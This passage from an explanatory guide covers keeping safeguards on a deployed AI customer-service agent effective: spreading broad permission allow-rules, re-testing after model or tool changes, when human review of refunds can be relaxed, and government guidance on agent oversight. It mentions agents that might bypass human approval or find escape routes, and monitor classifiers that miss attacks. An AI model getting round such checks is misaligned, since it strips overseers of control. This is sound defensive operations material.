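Blocked actions are also worth reviewing, because they are much more common than accidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that organisations define criteria for near-misses as well as incidents. If the adapter stops a refund at the last moment, the money is safe, but the shop should still find out why the earlier checks let the refund through.

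### How standing permissions spread

Approval requirements can weaken over time even when the software works as designed, as they have in Claude Code. By June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic reports that the share of users with an allow-rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

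Most of the rules were broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through a program such as `python`, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all active users, as seems likely, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote at least one broad one.

Part of the growth may come from rules accumulating. A rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so the share can rise even if users are not becoming more careless. The trend may also have changed since August, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default, because that mode suspends the broadest rules.

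An expiry date would prevent much of the accumulation. IMDA describes Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, where permission to edit files lasts for one session. Permission for a shell command is permanent, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles the approved one and adds something suspicious, such as writing an unexpected file. The shop could let every standing approval lapse after 30 days, so that someone must decide whether to renew it.

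### When old evidence lapses

Test results apply to a particular agent doing particular work. IMDA recommends listing the changes that trigger a new review, including model updates, changed tools and shifts in the business. It suggests a light review for a small change to the prompt and a full one for a new model. The shop should add a rise in volume to the list, which isn't among IMDA's examples.

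| Change | What lapses | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Shadow decisions and staging runs | Both, along with the search for keys and escape routes |
| New tool | Evidence that every effect passes through a safeguard | Tests of the tool's preview, outbox and limits, and a short shadow run |
| Tenfold rise in volume | Load tests and the manager's catch rate | Tests at the new volume, and planted requests |
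| Changed data, such as a first Christmas or a new country | Shadow decisions on the old kind of ticket | A fresh sample of the new tickets |

As volume rises, the harm can grow even if the agent's error rate stays the same. At 2,000 tickets a day, a rate of 0.1% means two harmful decisions every day instead of one every five days, and the manager's ten refunds become 100.

Earlier evidence that a safeguard works also stops being reliable when the safeguard's own model changes, even if the new version is better. On a hidden test set, Anthropic's strengthened classifier for auto mode caught about half of the attacks that the previous version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the previous version had caught. The shop should therefore repeat the tests its automated reviewer passed as well as those it failed.

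### A model update after 3,000 clean decisions

Suppose the shop has checked one decision on each of 3,000 tickets and found none harmful, which supports an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of harmful decisions. The supplier then replaces the model, so the count of checked decisions restarts at zero. If the new model makes harmful decisions 1% of the time, customers will experience two a day.

The old tickets are still useful if the shop stored the records the agent read. Running the new model on all 3,000 would cost about $1,000 at the computing price assumed earlier. If the new model proposes exactly the same action as before on 2,850 of them, reviewers don't need to read those again, because the actions they judged harmless are still harmless whichever model proposes them. Reading the other 150 at ten minutes each would take 25 hours and cost $1,000 in wages. If all 150 are harmless, the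 shop again has 3,000 decisions with no harmful actions. If the new model's true rate of harmful actions were 1%, about 30 of the 3,000 would be harmful, all of them among the 150, so the reviewers would almost certainly find the problem.

A replay is still weaker than a fresh run, because developers may have adjusted the agent's prompt to suit those tickets and customers' complaints change over time. The shop can add 300 new tickets in a day and a half, which on their own support a bound of 1%. It also has to repeat the staging tests, because the replay doesn't show what the new model does after its own first step. Until then, the shop can stay on the old model if the supplier allows that, or have the manager approve all 60 refunds a day, which takes her an hour.

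### Deciding when to relax a safeguard

Suppose the manager wants refunds between $50 and $100 to go ahead without her. If she has reviewed *n* of them and found none wrong, the chance that another review would catch a wrong one is probably below 3/*n*. Each catch saves at most $100, so further reviews save at most $300/*n* each on average. A one-minute review costs $0.67, so the reviews stop paying for themselves after about 450 clean refunds, or five months at three a day. For severe actions that could cost $10,000 and take five minutes to review, the threshold is 9,000 clean reviews.

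A manager who approves everything unread will also produce a clean record, so she should first do well on the planted requests. Thieves may try $90 claims once they learn that nobody reads them, so the shop can keep reading a random one in 20 and bring back full approval if it finds a wrong refund. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, does something similar with its internal IT requests. Its agent handles the simplest 60% without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. But Dayos can reverse all of those actions, so finding a mistake late does less harm there than it would at the shop.

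Replacing a safeguard is often safer than removing it. GovTech reduced the number of approval prompts by letting its developers run agents in sandboxes, where some commands no longer need a person's permission.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed government advice on these points is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends deploying agents in phases and evaluating them continuously to decide when to widen or roll back their access. It also recommends regularly testing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval. It says system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. It does not specify a required number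 of clean decisions or a minimum catch rate.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The agencies recommend having both people and AI systems test controls before use, and running drills for detection, response and recovery. AI systems are suitable testers only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm a critical system. After an incident, the organisation should verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.

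The NCSC's August advice, which is interim until formal guidance replaces it, calls for human oversight of higher-risk activity and regular reassessment of how much autonomy an agent has. Under earlier NCSC guidance, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an agent is not ready for release if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

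The guidance differs most on which tasks an agent should do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA accepts payments and other irreversible actions if they pass a human checkpoint, and describes a company whose agent runs the monthly payroll under a spending ceiling that a director sets before each run. Under the stricter guidance, our shop's agent would stay at the preview step and staff would keep issuing refunds themselves, because the job involves reading home addresses and moving money.
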